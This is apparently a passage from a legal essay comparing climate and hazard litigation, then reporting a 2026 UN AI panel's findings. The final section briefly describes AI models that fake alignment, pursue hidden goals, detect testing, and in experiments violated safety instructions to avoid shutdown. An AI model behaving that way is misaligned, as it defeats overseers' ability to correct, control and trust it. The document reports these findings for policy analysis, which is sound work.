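On 17 October 2024 the Ontario Court of Appeal unanimously ordered a new hearing. It did not disturb the scientific findings, but it changed the legal question. Ontario had chosen to pass a law requiring it to set a target and make a plan, and the court held that the province was "therefore, obligated to produce a plan and a target that were Charter compliant", as quoted in Law360's *Ontario Court of Appeal orders new hearing for youth-driven climate constitutional challenge*. On this view the province had already accepted a duty, so the claimants were not asking for a new one. The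 court left open whether a province may have no target at all, according to Mondaq's *Climate change suits against the government*. In May 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case.

On 25 November 2025, days before the new hearing, Ontario passed a budget bill that repealed the provisions the appeal judges had relied on, which required the province to set a target, prepare a climate plan and report on it. The Pointer's *Ford government will return to court in youth-led charter challenge* (2026) reports that the province blamed economic uncertainty from US tariffs, and that its environment minister said targets mattered less than results. But in January 2025 the environment ministry had projected that Ontario would miss even its weaker target by more than 3.5 million tonnes.

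The province now says the case is moot, meaning nothing remains for a court to decide. The claimants asked the Court of Appeal to reopen the appeal. The court refused on 5 August 2026, as CTV News' *7-year Ontario climate case heads back to lower court* reports, but it did not accept that the repeal had ended the case. It held that the original judge may still hear the matter with additional evidence and argument, according to Polyzogopoulos (2026) in *Court of Appeal Summaries*. The case has returned to Vermette, who had not set a date by 7 August.

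A court that relies on a government's own law doesn't have to choose a standard itself, but the government may be able to repeal that law during the case. Ontario had no comparable way to remove the scientific findings in Vermette's judgment.

### Plans judged against the government's own law

The Irish Supreme Court ruled against its government in July 2020 without deciding how far emissions had to fall. A 2015 law required the government to publish a plan specifying how it would achieve a low-carbon economy by 2050. The government published one in 2017, and the campaign group Friends of the Irish Environment challenged it. Neither side disputed the science. The seven judges unanimously quashed the plan because too much of it was vague. Chief Justice Frank Clarke wrote that a reasonable and interested member of the public had to be able to judge from the plan whether it was realistic.

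The campaign group had also relied on the rights to life and bodily integrity. The judges held that an organisation could not claim these rights for itself, so the group won only under the 2015 Act. Hurwitz had refused to order a plan because he would later have to decide whether it was sufficient. Clarke avoided that problem by asking whether the plan was specific, which he could decide by reading it. A government could in theory satisfy him with a detailed plan that postponed most of the cuts until the 2040s. In 2021 the Irish parliament passed a stronger law, with carbon budgets and a 51 per cent cut by 2030 from 2018 levels, though the governing parties had promised this before the judgment.

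In France, the highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, judged the government against a target that parliament had adopted, a 40 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030. Grande-Synthe, a town on the low-lying coast near Dunkirk, had asked the government to do more about climate change and then took it to court. In November 2020 the court gave the government three months to show that its policies could meet the target.

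The Conseil d'État was not convinced, because the official path required emissions to fall by only 6 per cent between 2019 and 2023 but by 12 per cent between 2024 and 2028, and official advisers doubted that existing policies would achieve the steeper cut. On 1 July 2021 the court ordered the government to take all useful measures to get back on course by the end of March 2022. In May 2023 it found that the government had still not done enough and set a new deadline of June 2024.

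The French judges used the 40 per cent target to check compliance, without asking whether it was high enough. By the time of their 2021 ruling, the EU had raised its joint target for 2030 from 40 to 55 per cent, so the target they enforced was already out of date. The government still had to change its policies to meet a target it couldn't call unrealistic. If French law had set a target of 20 per cent, the town would probably have lost.

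### South Korea's missing targets

South Korea's climate law promised carbon neutrality by 2050 and an emissions cut of at least 35 per cent from 2018 levels by 2030, which a decree raised to 40 per cent. The law set no targets for the years between 2030 and 2050. Several groups complained to the Constitutional Court, including teenagers and young children represented by their parents.

On 29 August 2024 the court held unanimously that the law violated the constitution because it contained no quantitative targets for 2031 to 2049. The judges asked whether the state had given people a minimum of protection, and concluded that the nineteen-year gap could shift an excessive burden onto the future. They gave parliament until the end of February 2026 to amend the law. Like the German court in Neubauer, a case about the years after 2030, they did not set the missing targets themselves.

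The complainants lost their other argument, that a 40 per cent cut by 2030 was too small. Five of the nine judges thought the government's yearly path towards the 2030 target was also unconstitutional, but such a finding needs six votes. The judges could see without calculation that targets were missing, whereas to decide whether 40 per cent was too low they would have had to assess South Korea's fair share. Science still mattered to the ruling on the missing targets, because nineteen years without a target is more serious when carbon dioxide accumulates.

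### Norway's exploration licences

On 28 October 2025, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway on Norway's 2016 decision to license companies to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Two environmental organisations and six individuals complained that Norway had not first assessed how burning the oil and gas, including what it exported, would affect the climate.

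The Court agreed that the right to private and family life requires a state, before it allows production, to estimate the resulting emissions at home and abroad using the best available science, and to check whether the project is compatible with its climate obligations. The public must have a say while the state can still refuse. But the Court unanimously found no violation. Exploration may find nothing, and Norway requires a separate approval before production starts, so the judges accepted that it could assess the emissions at that stage.

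The judges asked what the state had to find out and by when, and they did not rely on any percentage or carbon budget. The organisations established a duty that may help later claimants, but they lost their own case because the Court considered that Norway still had time to fulfil it.

### Thirteen rulings compared

The table lists these rulings and the earlier ones in date order. It gives the result on appeal for Klimaatzaak and Shell, and the first ruling for Mathur.

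| Ruling | Did the court accept the science? | What it compared the pledge or conduct with | Did it order a number? | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgenda (Netherlands, 2019) | Yes | An IPCC range that governments had adopted | 25% by 2020 | Claimants |
| Juliana (United States, 2020) | Yes, without a trial | Nothing, because the claimants lacked standing | No | Government |
| Friends of the Irish Environment (2020) | Yes | The detail that Irish law required | No | Claimants |
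| Neubauer (Germany, 2021) | Yes, but it doubted the exact carbon budget | Germany's own temperature goal, using a carbon budget as evidence | No | Claimants, in part |
| Grande-Synthe (France, 2021) | Yes | France's own target for 2030 | 40% by 2030, from French law | Claimants |
| Mathur (Ontario, 2023) | Yes | The cuts needed worldwide | No | Government |
| Klimaatzaak (Belgium, 2023) | Yes | Science on the need for cuts, and probably the EU target | 55% by 2030 | Claimants, except against Wallonia |
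| KlimaSeniorinnen (Strasbourg, 2024) | Yes | Five criteria, including a carbon budget or equivalent | No | The association |
| Climate law case (South Korea, 2024) | Yes | The constitution's minimum level of protection | No | Claimants, in part |
| Shell (Netherlands, 2024) | Yes, but it found no agreed percentage | Global and industry pathways | No | Shell |
| Pabai (Australia, 2025) | Yes | The best available science on 1.5°C | No | Government |
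| Greenpeace Nordic (Strasbourg, 2025) | Yes | The duty to assess emissions before production | No | Government |
| Bonaire (Netherlands, 2026) | Yes | The Strasbourg criteria and the climate treaties | No | Claimants, on most points |

The judges in all thirteen cases accepted that warming is dangerous. Claimants won at least part of eight cases and lost five, so their success must have depended on something else. Judges Wigney and Vermette both found that the targets fell well short of what the science called for, but dismissed the claims. The Irish and French courts ruled against their governments without deciding whether the governments' goals were high enough. In most of the successful cases, judges could point to a duty in a statute, a constitution or the European Convention that clearly covered what the government had done.

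The five losses fit the four stages at which Eckes and colleagues say courts worry about overstepping their role. *Juliana* failed on whether the court could hear the claim. In *Pabai* and *Mathur* the judges found no duty, and in the Norwegian case the court found a duty but no breach. Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but won because the judges could not say by how much. Scientific agreement about the danger was not enough for the claimants to win at any of these stages.

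Three courts ordered specific emissions cuts, and only the Urgenda figure came from an IPCC report. The French figure came from parliament, and the Belgian one most likely came from the EU. The narrow reading therefore needs a small correction, because these courts relied on figures agreed by either scientists or politicians.

A defender of a larger role for science could fairly reply that these laws exist because legislators listened to climate scientists. The French parliament had scientific reasons for choosing 40 per cent, and Ireland is very unlikely to have passed a climate law in 2015 if the IPCC had been divided. This means a court can decide a case without a scientific figure if a legislature has already turned the science into law. Scientists did not disagree about the danger in any of the thirteen cases, so the cases don't show what happens when they do. They therefore don't refute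 the strong reading, on which no claim can succeed without agreed science.

### How far famous cases can be trusted

Lawyers and journalists talk about these thirteen rulings because most were the first of their kind or had a surprising result. Claimants have brought many more challenges to national climate policy, and cases that are lost early attract little notice elsewhere. In January 2026, for example, a court in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan dismissed a challenge to the continued use of coal power. *Court strikes down coal challenge in Saskatchewan* (Bulowski) reports the judge's view that courts should not dictate climate policy. A typical claimant's chance of winning is therefore probably lower than the roughly 60 per cent success rate in these rulings, where claimants won eight of thirteen.

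The selection of cases does less to weaken the finding that agreed science is not sufficient, because one claimant who lost even though the science was accepted is enough to establish it. Similarly, the Irish ruling alone shows that a claimant can win without a figure for emission cuts. The claim that legal duties explain the results is much less secure, since it rests on comparing a few cases from countries with very different laws. All but one of the thirteen cases come from Europe or from English-speaking countries, and higher courts may still change several of the rulings, including Pabai, Shell and Bonaire.

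Two pending cases against the Canadian government offer a better comparison because the country and the science are the same and only the legal measure differs. In June 2026, Sophia Mathur, the lead claimant in Ontario, and other campaigners argued that Canada's plan for 2030 does not comply with the country's Net-Zero Accountability Act. The government asked the Federal Court to throw out the case, but the judge refused in September, according to The Canadian Press' *Judge rejects federal bid to quash case over greenhouse gas emission targets* (2026).

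The other case relies on the constitutional rights to life and security. Fifteen young people filed it in 2019, and the trial opened in Vancouver on 26 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Canadian youths ask court to impose binding climate protections*. The government's lawyer argued that Canada cannot satisfy the duty the claimants want, because climate change needs a global solution. That objection is much weaker against the campaigners who rely on the Net-Zero Accountability Act, because parliament has already decided what Canada must do.

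## Rights cases about dangers with no agreed probability

The climate rulings don't settle what a court does when scientists disagree about a danger. Cases about rubbish, cyanide, nuclear reactors and a particle collider offer more guidance. In several, the European Court of Human Rights found a state at fault even though nobody had calculated the probability of harm. In others, people who feared a catastrophe lost, most of them before any judge had weighed the evidence for it.

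### The rubbish tip at Ümraniye

Four district councils in Istanbul had shared a rubbish tip at Ümraniye since the 1970s, and poor families had built a shanty town around it without permission. Rotting refuse gives off methane, which can explode when it mixes with air. In May 1991, according to a case summary by Lexploria, experts reporting to a district court warned that the tip broke the technical regulations and that nobody had taken precautions against an explosion. The councils asked for the report to be set aside, and the mayors began to quarrel over it. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded and set off a landslide of refuse. It killed 39 people, including nine members of Maşallah Öneryıldız's family, according to Quimbee's *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*.

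In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), seventeen judges of the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Turkey had violated the right to life. An expert report had explained how an explosion could happen at a rubbish tip but hadn't estimated how likely one was, and the judges didn't ask for that. They reasoned that the danger had existed well before the report and could only have grown while the tip kept running in the same way, so the authorities knew, or should have known, that the people living beside it were in real and immediate danger. Judges Türmen and Maruste (2002), who had dissented on Article 2 when a smaller panel first decided the case, also accepted that the experts had revealed such a danger.

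Turkey should have had working rules for licensing and supervising the site, and should have acted once it knew of the danger. The Court thought a system for drawing off the gas would have been effective and affordable. Turkey objected that the families had built illegally, but officials had tolerated the settlement for years and had collected council tax there. Warning the residents would not have been enough without practical measures to make them safer.

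This is the easiest of the cases for a claimant. No expert disputed how methane behaves, and by 2004 the judges knew that the warning had been right. A family that sued in 1992 could have cited the same report, but no explosion. Under the Court's reasoning they should still have won, because Article 2 can apply when nobody has died, but the ruling doesn't prove that they would have.

### Cyanide in Romania and Turkey

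Vasile Tătar and his son Paul lived near a gold mine in Baia Mare, Romania, that used cyanide to extract gold. On 30 January 2000 a dam at the mine burst and released about 100,000 cubic metres of contaminated water, and the company did not stop work, according to the United Nations study cited in InforMEA's *Affaire Tătar v. Roumanie*. The contaminated water reached the Danube, and Hungary estimated that it killed 1,000 tonnes of fish (Council of Europe's *Tătar v. Romania*). Paul had asthma, which the family blamed on the cyanide.

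The European Court of Human Rights found no proof that exposure to cyanide had made the asthma worse, and the Tătars would have lost if their case had depended on such proof. They had relied on the right to life, but the judges considered the case under Article 8, the right to private and family life, and asked how Romania had handled the risk. A 1993 study, done before the mine opened, had already described the dangers of the process. ECHR Blog's *Environmental Pollution Judgment* (2009) reports the Court's conclusion that Romania had not sufficiently evaluated those risks and had given the public no access to the existing studies before or after the accident.

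The judges referred twice to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty doesn't justify postponing protection against serious harm. Romania had to assess the risk before it licensed the mine, keep watching it afterwards, and publish what it learned so that residents could challenge the decision. The Court found a violation but awarded the Tătars no damages because of the scientific doubt about asthma.

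*Taşkın and Others v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a gold mine where nothing had gone wrong and official assessments of the risks conflicted. In 1997 Turkey's highest administrative court ruled against the mine's operating permit because of the risks to health and the environment. According to Mines and Communities, the state's scientific research institute reported in October 1999, at the prime minister's request, that those risks had disappeared or fallen below an acceptable level. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless found violations of Article 8 and of the right to a fair hearing. It held that Article 8 covers dangers identified in an environmental impact assessment if they are closely enough connected with the lives of the people exposed.

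Taşkın shows that a government can't always avoid liability by producing a reassuring report. But it is a weaker precedent on disputed science than it looks, because the Turkish courts had already settled the dispute in the residents' favour and the authorities had been slow to obey. The Global Health and Human Rights Database records that the provincial governor's office at first refused to recognise the ruling and kept supporting the mine.

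### Toxic waste in Campania

Criminal groups, businesses and householders spent decades dumping, burying and burning waste in the countryside between Naples and Caserta. An environmental group named the area the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires, in 2003. The official list of affected municipalities later grew to ninety, with about 2.9 million inhabitants.

The evidence described in the European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) built up slowly, and much of it came from the Italian state:

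- In 1996 a parliamentary commission reported that the authorities had known about illegal dumping since at least 1988. It cited a local health authority's finding that death rates from cancer had doubled in 35 municipalities.
- In 1997 a former member of one of the criminal groups told parliament about the systematic burial of hazardous waste. His statements remained a state secret until 2013.
- In 1998 a second commission asked for research into whether the waste was causing cancer.
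- Between 2000 and 2002 the regional environmental agency found about 980 illegal tips.
- In 2004 a study in *The Lancet Oncology* reported rising cancer mortality in part of the area. Its authors called for an urgent investigation of the link with waste.
- In 2011 the US Navy issued precautionary measures for its staff living and working nearby.

Italy argued that nobody had proved that this pollution had caused any particular applicant's illness, though it didn't deny that dioxins and heavy metals can kill. This was true, and the early studies had not established a definite causal link even for the population as a whole. In Cannavacciuolo, the Court declined to require proof that the pollution had made each applicant ill, although in Brincat, the case about asbestos in a Maltese shipyard, it had looked closely at each man's disease before deciding whether Article 2 applied.

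The studies satisfied the judges that there was a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life. The judges also had to find the risk imminent, which normally suggests that something is about to happen. They treated this requirement as met because the applicants had lived for years in places the state had listed as polluted, and the pollution was still going on. This stretches the meaning of "imminent", but cancer takes so long to develop that it would otherwise almost never qualify.

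The Court answered the scientific objection by holding that uncertainty about the effects on a particular person "cannot negate the existence of a protective duty". One of the main parts of that duty is to investigate the risk. If a state could use incomplete science as a defence, it would benefit from never commissioning research. The Court tied this reasoning to the fact that the authorities had long known about the general risk.

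Italy had to find out which areas were polluted and how badly, study the effects on health, fight the dumping itself, and give residents the information they needed to judge their own risk. It could largely choose how. The Court reviewed whether Italy had been diligent, which a judge can do without knowing how many cancers the waste caused. It gave heavy weight to the government's delays. Italy had made no systematic effort to map the pollution before December 2013. It did not issue a rule on how to assess contaminated farmland until 2019, though the law had provided for one since 2006. In a regional clean-up programme that also covered sites outside the Terra dei Fuochi, work was complete at 3 per cent of sites by 2019 and had not begun at about 70 per cent.

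The remedy also sets no permitted level of dioxin or target for cancer deaths. Italy has two years from the date the judgment became final to draw up a comprehensive strategy, create an independent monitoring body and open a public information platform. FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* (2025) calls the judgment the first in which the Court found a violation of Article 2 in a case about environmental pollution.

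The Court was much stricter about who could complain. Seven individuals won, but it rejected others because they had applied too late or because there was too little evidence that they or their relatives had lived in an affected area. It also rejected the associations, holding that the special rule that let an association win KlimaSeniorinnen applies only to climate change.

L.C.B. v. United Kingdom, decided in 1998, shows a limit to this duty. A woman with leukaemia complained that the state had never warned her parents about her father's possible exposure to radiation during nuclear tests in the 1950s. The judges ruled against her, holding that the state would have had to act only if, given what it knew at the time, his exposure had seemed likely to create a real risk to her health. Unlike the authorities in Campania, who knew that something was wrong and had not measured it, the British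 authorities had no good reason to think there was anything to warn about.

### Swiss reactors and the right to a hearing

In 1990 the operator of the Mühleberg nuclear power station in Switzerland applied for an unlimited licence and permission to produce 10 per cent more electricity. People living within about five kilometres objected that the plant had serious construction defects. The Swiss government rejected their objections and granted a limited licence, and no court could review its decision. The residents complained to Strasbourg under Article 6 of the Convention, which entitles people to have a court decide disputes about their civil rights.

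Article 6 applies only if a dispute's outcome directly decides such a right. In Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland, in August 1997, the European Court of Human Rights held by twelve votes to eight that the residents' dispute did not meet this test. They had failed to show that the plant exposed them personally to a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent. The link between the licence and their right to physical safety was therefore too remote, and they had no right to a hearing.

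This reasoning wrongly required the residents to establish how dangerous the plant was before a court would examine that question. Judge Louis-Edmond Pettiti, dissenting, asked whether the local population had to be irradiated before it could go to court. The residents objected to the condition of a particular reactor a few kilometres from their homes, so their case would have survived a rule excluding only wholly fanciful claims, which would make sense at this stage.

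In April 2000, the Court confirmed this approach by twelve votes to five in Athanassoglou v. Switzerland, a case about a licence for the Beznau II reactor. It added a reason that depended less on probability. The Court thought the residents were really disputing the use of nuclear energy, or at least trying to move the final decision on each plant from the government to the courts, and it said each country should decide democratically how to regulate nuclear power. Judge Hurwitz gave much the same reason in Juliana for leaving climate policy to Congress and the president.

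The complaints in both cases were about access to a court, so the judges did not decide whether the reactors were safe or whether Switzerland had protected the residents' lives. A later claimant who relied directly on Article 2 or 8 could therefore argue that the rulings don't bind her case. But she would still have to show a real and imminent risk, and the Court regarded a reactor accident as too hypothetical even to justify a hearing.

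### Kalkar and the risk that everyone bears

The German Federal Constitutional Court considered nuclear risk nearly twenty years before Balmer-Schafroth. A neighbour had challenged the licence for a reactor at Kalkar, a fast breeder that would produce more nuclear fuel than it used. The administrative court hearing his case doubted that parliament could leave such a weighty decision to the licensing authorities, so it asked the Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act was valid. The Constitutional Court upheld the Act on 8 August 1978.

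The Act allowed a licence only if the operator took the precautions required by the "state of science and technology". The judges explained this standard by comparing it with two weaker ones. Under the "generally recognised rules of technology", an authority has to establish only what most practitioners accept. The "state of technology" requires the most advanced engineering methods available, even if few people use them yet. The state of science and technology requires whatever precautions the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary. If engineers can't yet provide them, the authority must refuse the licence.

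This standard imposes a legal requirement without setting a number. When researchers discover a new way for a reactor to fail, the requirement changes without parliament having to amend the Act. The judges thought this protected life better than a fixed limit that would soon be out of date.

The judges held that a licence is lawful if, given the state of science and technology, the damage is practically excluded. They did not require absolute safety, because human knowledge rests on experience and may always turn out to be wrong, so a law that ruled out every conceivable danger would prohibit almost all technology. The risk that remains beyond the threshold of "practical reason" is called residual risk, which the judges described as inescapable and as a burden that all citizens must bear as members of society.

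How unlikely damage has to be before it counts as practically excluded is a hard question, and "practical reason" doesn't answer it. Kalkar leaves it mostly to parliament and the regulators. In 2016 the same court accepted that parliament could bring forward the closure of Germany's reactors after the Fukushima accident, without new findings about how dangerous they were. The amount of residual risk people must bear is therefore partly a political choice, much like the choice of a temperature limit. (The Kalkar reactor itself never ran, and its site is now an amusement park.)

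### The collider that might destroy the Earth

The Large Hadron Collider is a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre ring-shaped tunnel under the Swiss-French border. CERN, the European organisation for nuclear research, runs it to smash particles together at almost the speed of light. Some physicists thought the collisions might create microscopic black holes, and a few critics feared that these would survive and grow until they swallowed the planet.

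A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN's collider, asked the German courts to intervene. She wanted them to make Germany, as a CERN member, press for a limit on the collider's energy until somebody had disproved the danger by observation. She said that, at worst, the Earth had less than five years left. The administrative courts refused, and the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) declined to take up her complaint on 18 February 2010.

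#### A demanding rule for governments

The order's principles are surprisingly favourable to claimants. The greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Science must practically exclude an apocalyptic event. If experts are seriously discussing such an event, or at least can't entirely rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions, and if it is taking part in the risky activity, it must stop.

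In ordinary cases, a German claimant has to show that the state did nothing to protect her or that its measures were wholly inadequate. The collider case made it necessary to ask what she must show about the danger itself. The judges set several requirements:

- She must explain coherently how the activity could lead to the harm. Pointing to a few isolated warnings isn't enough.
- She can't meet this burden by challenging the state to refute her.
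- She must deal with the counterarguments, at a level that specialists would take seriously.
- Her supporting assumptions must not contradict well-tested knowledge in the field. General distrust of the laws of physics doesn't count as an argument.
- Someone must be able to test her account independently. She can't invent a chain of events for one experiment and then cite the feared result as proof of the danger.

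These requirements apply in full, however large the feared disaster. Otherwise, the judges said, anybody could stop any research project by making up a suitable prediction of disaster. The claimant relied on ideas, among them an "atto-quasar", that by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline. The judges distinguished her case from Kalkar, in which everyone agreed that radioactivity kills and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it, because she had not shown that there was any danger to contain.

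#### Why the size of the disaster can't decide the case

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, argues that the usual legal tools break down when the alleged harm is the end of the world. One of them is a formula associated with the American judge Learned Hand. A precaution is required if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking it, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose that abandoning the collider would waste the 8 billion dollars that Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* gives as its price. Suppose also that each of the roughly 7 billion people then alive counts as a loss of one million dollars, which is low by the standards of US regulators. L is then 7,000 trillion dollars, and a chance of disaster above about one in 900,000 would justify giving up the machine. If future generations count too, the threshold falls much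 further.

A judge cannot tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion by listening to witnesses, so the formula would favour whoever describes the largest disaster, unless its probability is exactly zero. Courts can avoid this by first requiring a coherent account of the danger, but a claimant who is right about a danger that nobody yet knows how to explain would then lose.

#### How the safety assessment helped

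CERN had commissioned official reviews of the danger. In the one from 2008, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues looked at microscopic black holes and several other hypothetical objects and found no risk. The case against a disaster had several layers:

1. The collider might not produce black holes at all.
2. If it did, they should evaporate at once, according to a theory of Stephen Hawking's.
3. If Hawking was wrong, the Earth's own history would still be reassuring. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years. A brochure from KIT, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, estimates that it would take about a million such colliders to match the number.
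4. Black holes made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, whereas some made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones, and astronomers can see that these stars have survived.

The claimant focused on Hawking's theory. The judges could answer that the collider's safety didn't depend on that theory, because the later arguments hold even if black holes are stable.

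The assessment also settled whether the government had met its legal duty. Under the order, a state must draw on the available knowledge and have experts assess the risk. Once it has done so responsibly, judges have no standard for substituting their own assessment. Germany could point to CERN's reviews, and its parliament's research service had examined the black-hole question separately in 2008 (Lübbert (2008), in *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN*). CERN's reports continued to help the defendants after 2010. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes an official German notice of a later ruling, according to which the 2003 and 2008 reports meant that a hazard was "impossible" given the state of science.

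Johnson is much less comfortable with this reliance on CERN. He notes that John Ellis, one of the reviewers, called critics "nuts" and gave a talk meant to provide CERN's staff with "ammunition" against them. Rainer Plaga, a physicist who disputed the safety case, raised an objection about the size of black holes that two of the case's main defenders never answered. Every specialist also had a personal stake, either in a career in physics or in the planet's survival. Johnson suggests that a judge who can't assess the physics could still ask whether the underlying theory is likely to be defective and whether the scientists may have made mistakes or been credulous, careless or biased.

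A judge could apply Johnson's tests without being a physicist. The German court did not apply them when it dismissed the complaint that the government had simply adopted the majority's view, and its order would have been more convincing if it had. The result would almost certainly have been the same, because professional bodies in the United States and Britain had endorsed the safety review, and an astronomer with no connection to CERN can check whether old white dwarfs exist. The tests would matter more where the only people able to assess a danger work for those creating it.

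#### The parallel lawsuits

Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish writer, sued the US government in Hawaii in March 2008. They sought an injunction, arguing that American law required an environmental study because the United States had helped to pay for the collider. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that year, holding that the government's part in the project was too small for the law to apply. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that politics was the proper place for it.

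The claimants appealed and lost again in 2010, this time for failing to show a "credible threat of harm" (Zyga (2010), in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*). Like the residents near the Swiss reactors, they had to establish a danger before a court would examine it. Other challenges ended sooner. Johnson reports that a Swiss court dismissed one because a treaty gives CERN immunity, and that the European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. Only the German courts came close to addressing the substance of the claims.

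### What separated the winners from the losers

The table compares the cases on four points. The row for Kalkar describes the challenge to the Atomic Energy Act.

| Case | Earlier incident or visible harm | Official warning | People at risk | Expert opinion | Claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Öneryıldız | Explosion with 39 deaths | Yes, from experts reporting to a court | Families beside the tip | Danger real | Won |
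| Tătar | Cyanide spill | Yes, in an earlier study | Residents near the mine | Danger real, effect on asthma unproven | Won |
| Taşkın | None | Yes, but a later report disagreed | Residents near the mine | Divided on whether the risk was acceptable | Won |
| Cannavacciuolo | Decades of dumping, rising cancer rates | Yes, from parliamentary commissions | Residents of listed municipalities | Danger real, individual effects unproven | Won |
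| Kalkar | None | Parliament knew of the danger | Neighbours of the reactor | Radioactivity deadly, control disputed | Lost |
| Balmer-Schafroth and Athanassoglou | None | No | Residents near the reactors | Safety of the plants disputed | Lost |
| Collider, Germany and United States | None | No, official reviews found no risk | Everyone | Most ruled the danger out | Lost |

An earlier incident helps applicants because they can point to something that happened instead of arguing about probability, but the claim in Taşkın succeeded without one. An official warning seems more important. All four successful claims in Strasbourg had one, because the Court holds a state liable for what it knew or should have known, and a report by the state's own experts is the simplest proof that it knew. In the same way, the reassuring assessment of the collider counted against the applicants.

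This could reward governments that avoid investigating possible dangers. Cannavacciuolo partly prevents this by making research itself a duty, but that duty begins only once the authorities have some reason to be worried, so the first warning has to come from another source.

Whether victims can be identified matters less than the language of the case law suggests. The Swiss villagers were easy to identify and lost, while claimants in Campania won even though the official list of polluted towns covers 2.9 million people. The Strasbourg court mainly looks for a connection between the claimant and the danger, such as an address in a polluted town. When a danger threatens the whole world, either nobody has such a connection or everybody does. The German judges didn't hold this against the woman in Zurich, and treated the scale of the feared harm as a reason to require a lower probability.

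The cases settle part of the argument about whether a claim needs agreed science. The strong reading of "precondition" is that it always does. Tătar and Cannavacciuolo disprove that reading if it requires agreement on how probable the harm is, because nobody in either case could give the probability, and in both the link to the claimants' own illnesses remained unproven. The cases are consistent with the strong reading if experts need only agree that the danger exists, since no expert doubted that methane, cyanide and dioxin can kill. The Strasbourg rulings also fit the narrow reading well. None set a numerical level of safety, and the Court told Italy to plan, monitor and inform.

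The table has no case in which respected experts were evenly split over whether a catastrophic danger existed. The German order suggests that in such a case a claimant with a serious, published argument would be entitled to precautions, while the Swiss rulings suggest that she might not get a hearing. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), see no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, but argue that the precautionary principle still requires states to regulate it.

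## What scientific assessments and risk estimates say about AI catastrophe

A court assessing the danger of advanced AI could start with two international assessments. A group of experts working at the request of governments published the first in February 2026, and a smaller United Nations panel of scientists published the second in July. Both describe ways AI could cause a catastrophe. The people who have estimated the probability of one are mostly survey respondents and forecasters, and their estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

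### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence through Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they don't speak for their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they publish a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can add shorter briefs. They may not deal with military AI.

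Governments influenced who would write the report but have no power over its text. The UN Secretary-General proposed 40 names after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Two Americans sit on the panel. Cyprus welcomed it on behalf of all EU members and of other countries including Switzerland, Norway, Canada and Australia. A claimant in The Hague could therefore show that her government had publicly supported the panel, but not that it had approved any of the panel's findings.

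Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, defended this arrangement at the United Nations launch briefing. He said that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences, and gave the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's executive summary as an example. That is a good reason to keep governments away from the text, but an IPCC summary is so hard for a defendant state to disown because governments approve it, and the panel has given up that advantage.

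The panel first met in March 2026, and Ressa said the members wrote their text in about a month and a half. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

#### Losing control of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, for example by browsing the web or running code. The panel writes that the risk of losing control of such agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. The panel also thinks current oversight can't reliably catch a model that only pretends to accept its training, works secretly towards other goals, or recognises that it is being tested.

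In laboratory experiments, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also cites a report that developers use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up AI progress, which would make AI harder to control because people might eventually have to supervise systems that can outsmart them.

#### Misuse by people

The panel's evidence on misuse is most detailed for cyberattacks. On a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

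Biological weapons could kill far more people, but the panel knows less about them. It reports that AI is reducing the expertise needed to develop and use a bioengineered agent. It also says that scientists poorly understand the extent of this risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. The panel leaves out military biological and chemical risks because of the ban on military subjects.

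#### The gaps the panel admits

The panel names seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. They include chemical and biological misuse, the effects of AI on jobs, its use of energy and water, and whether existing rules for AI work. Loss of control isn't on the list, but this may mean little, since the panel offers the list only as examples and elsewhere calls keeping agents controllable an unsolved problem. It seems confident that current methods of control are inadequate, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are to fail badly.

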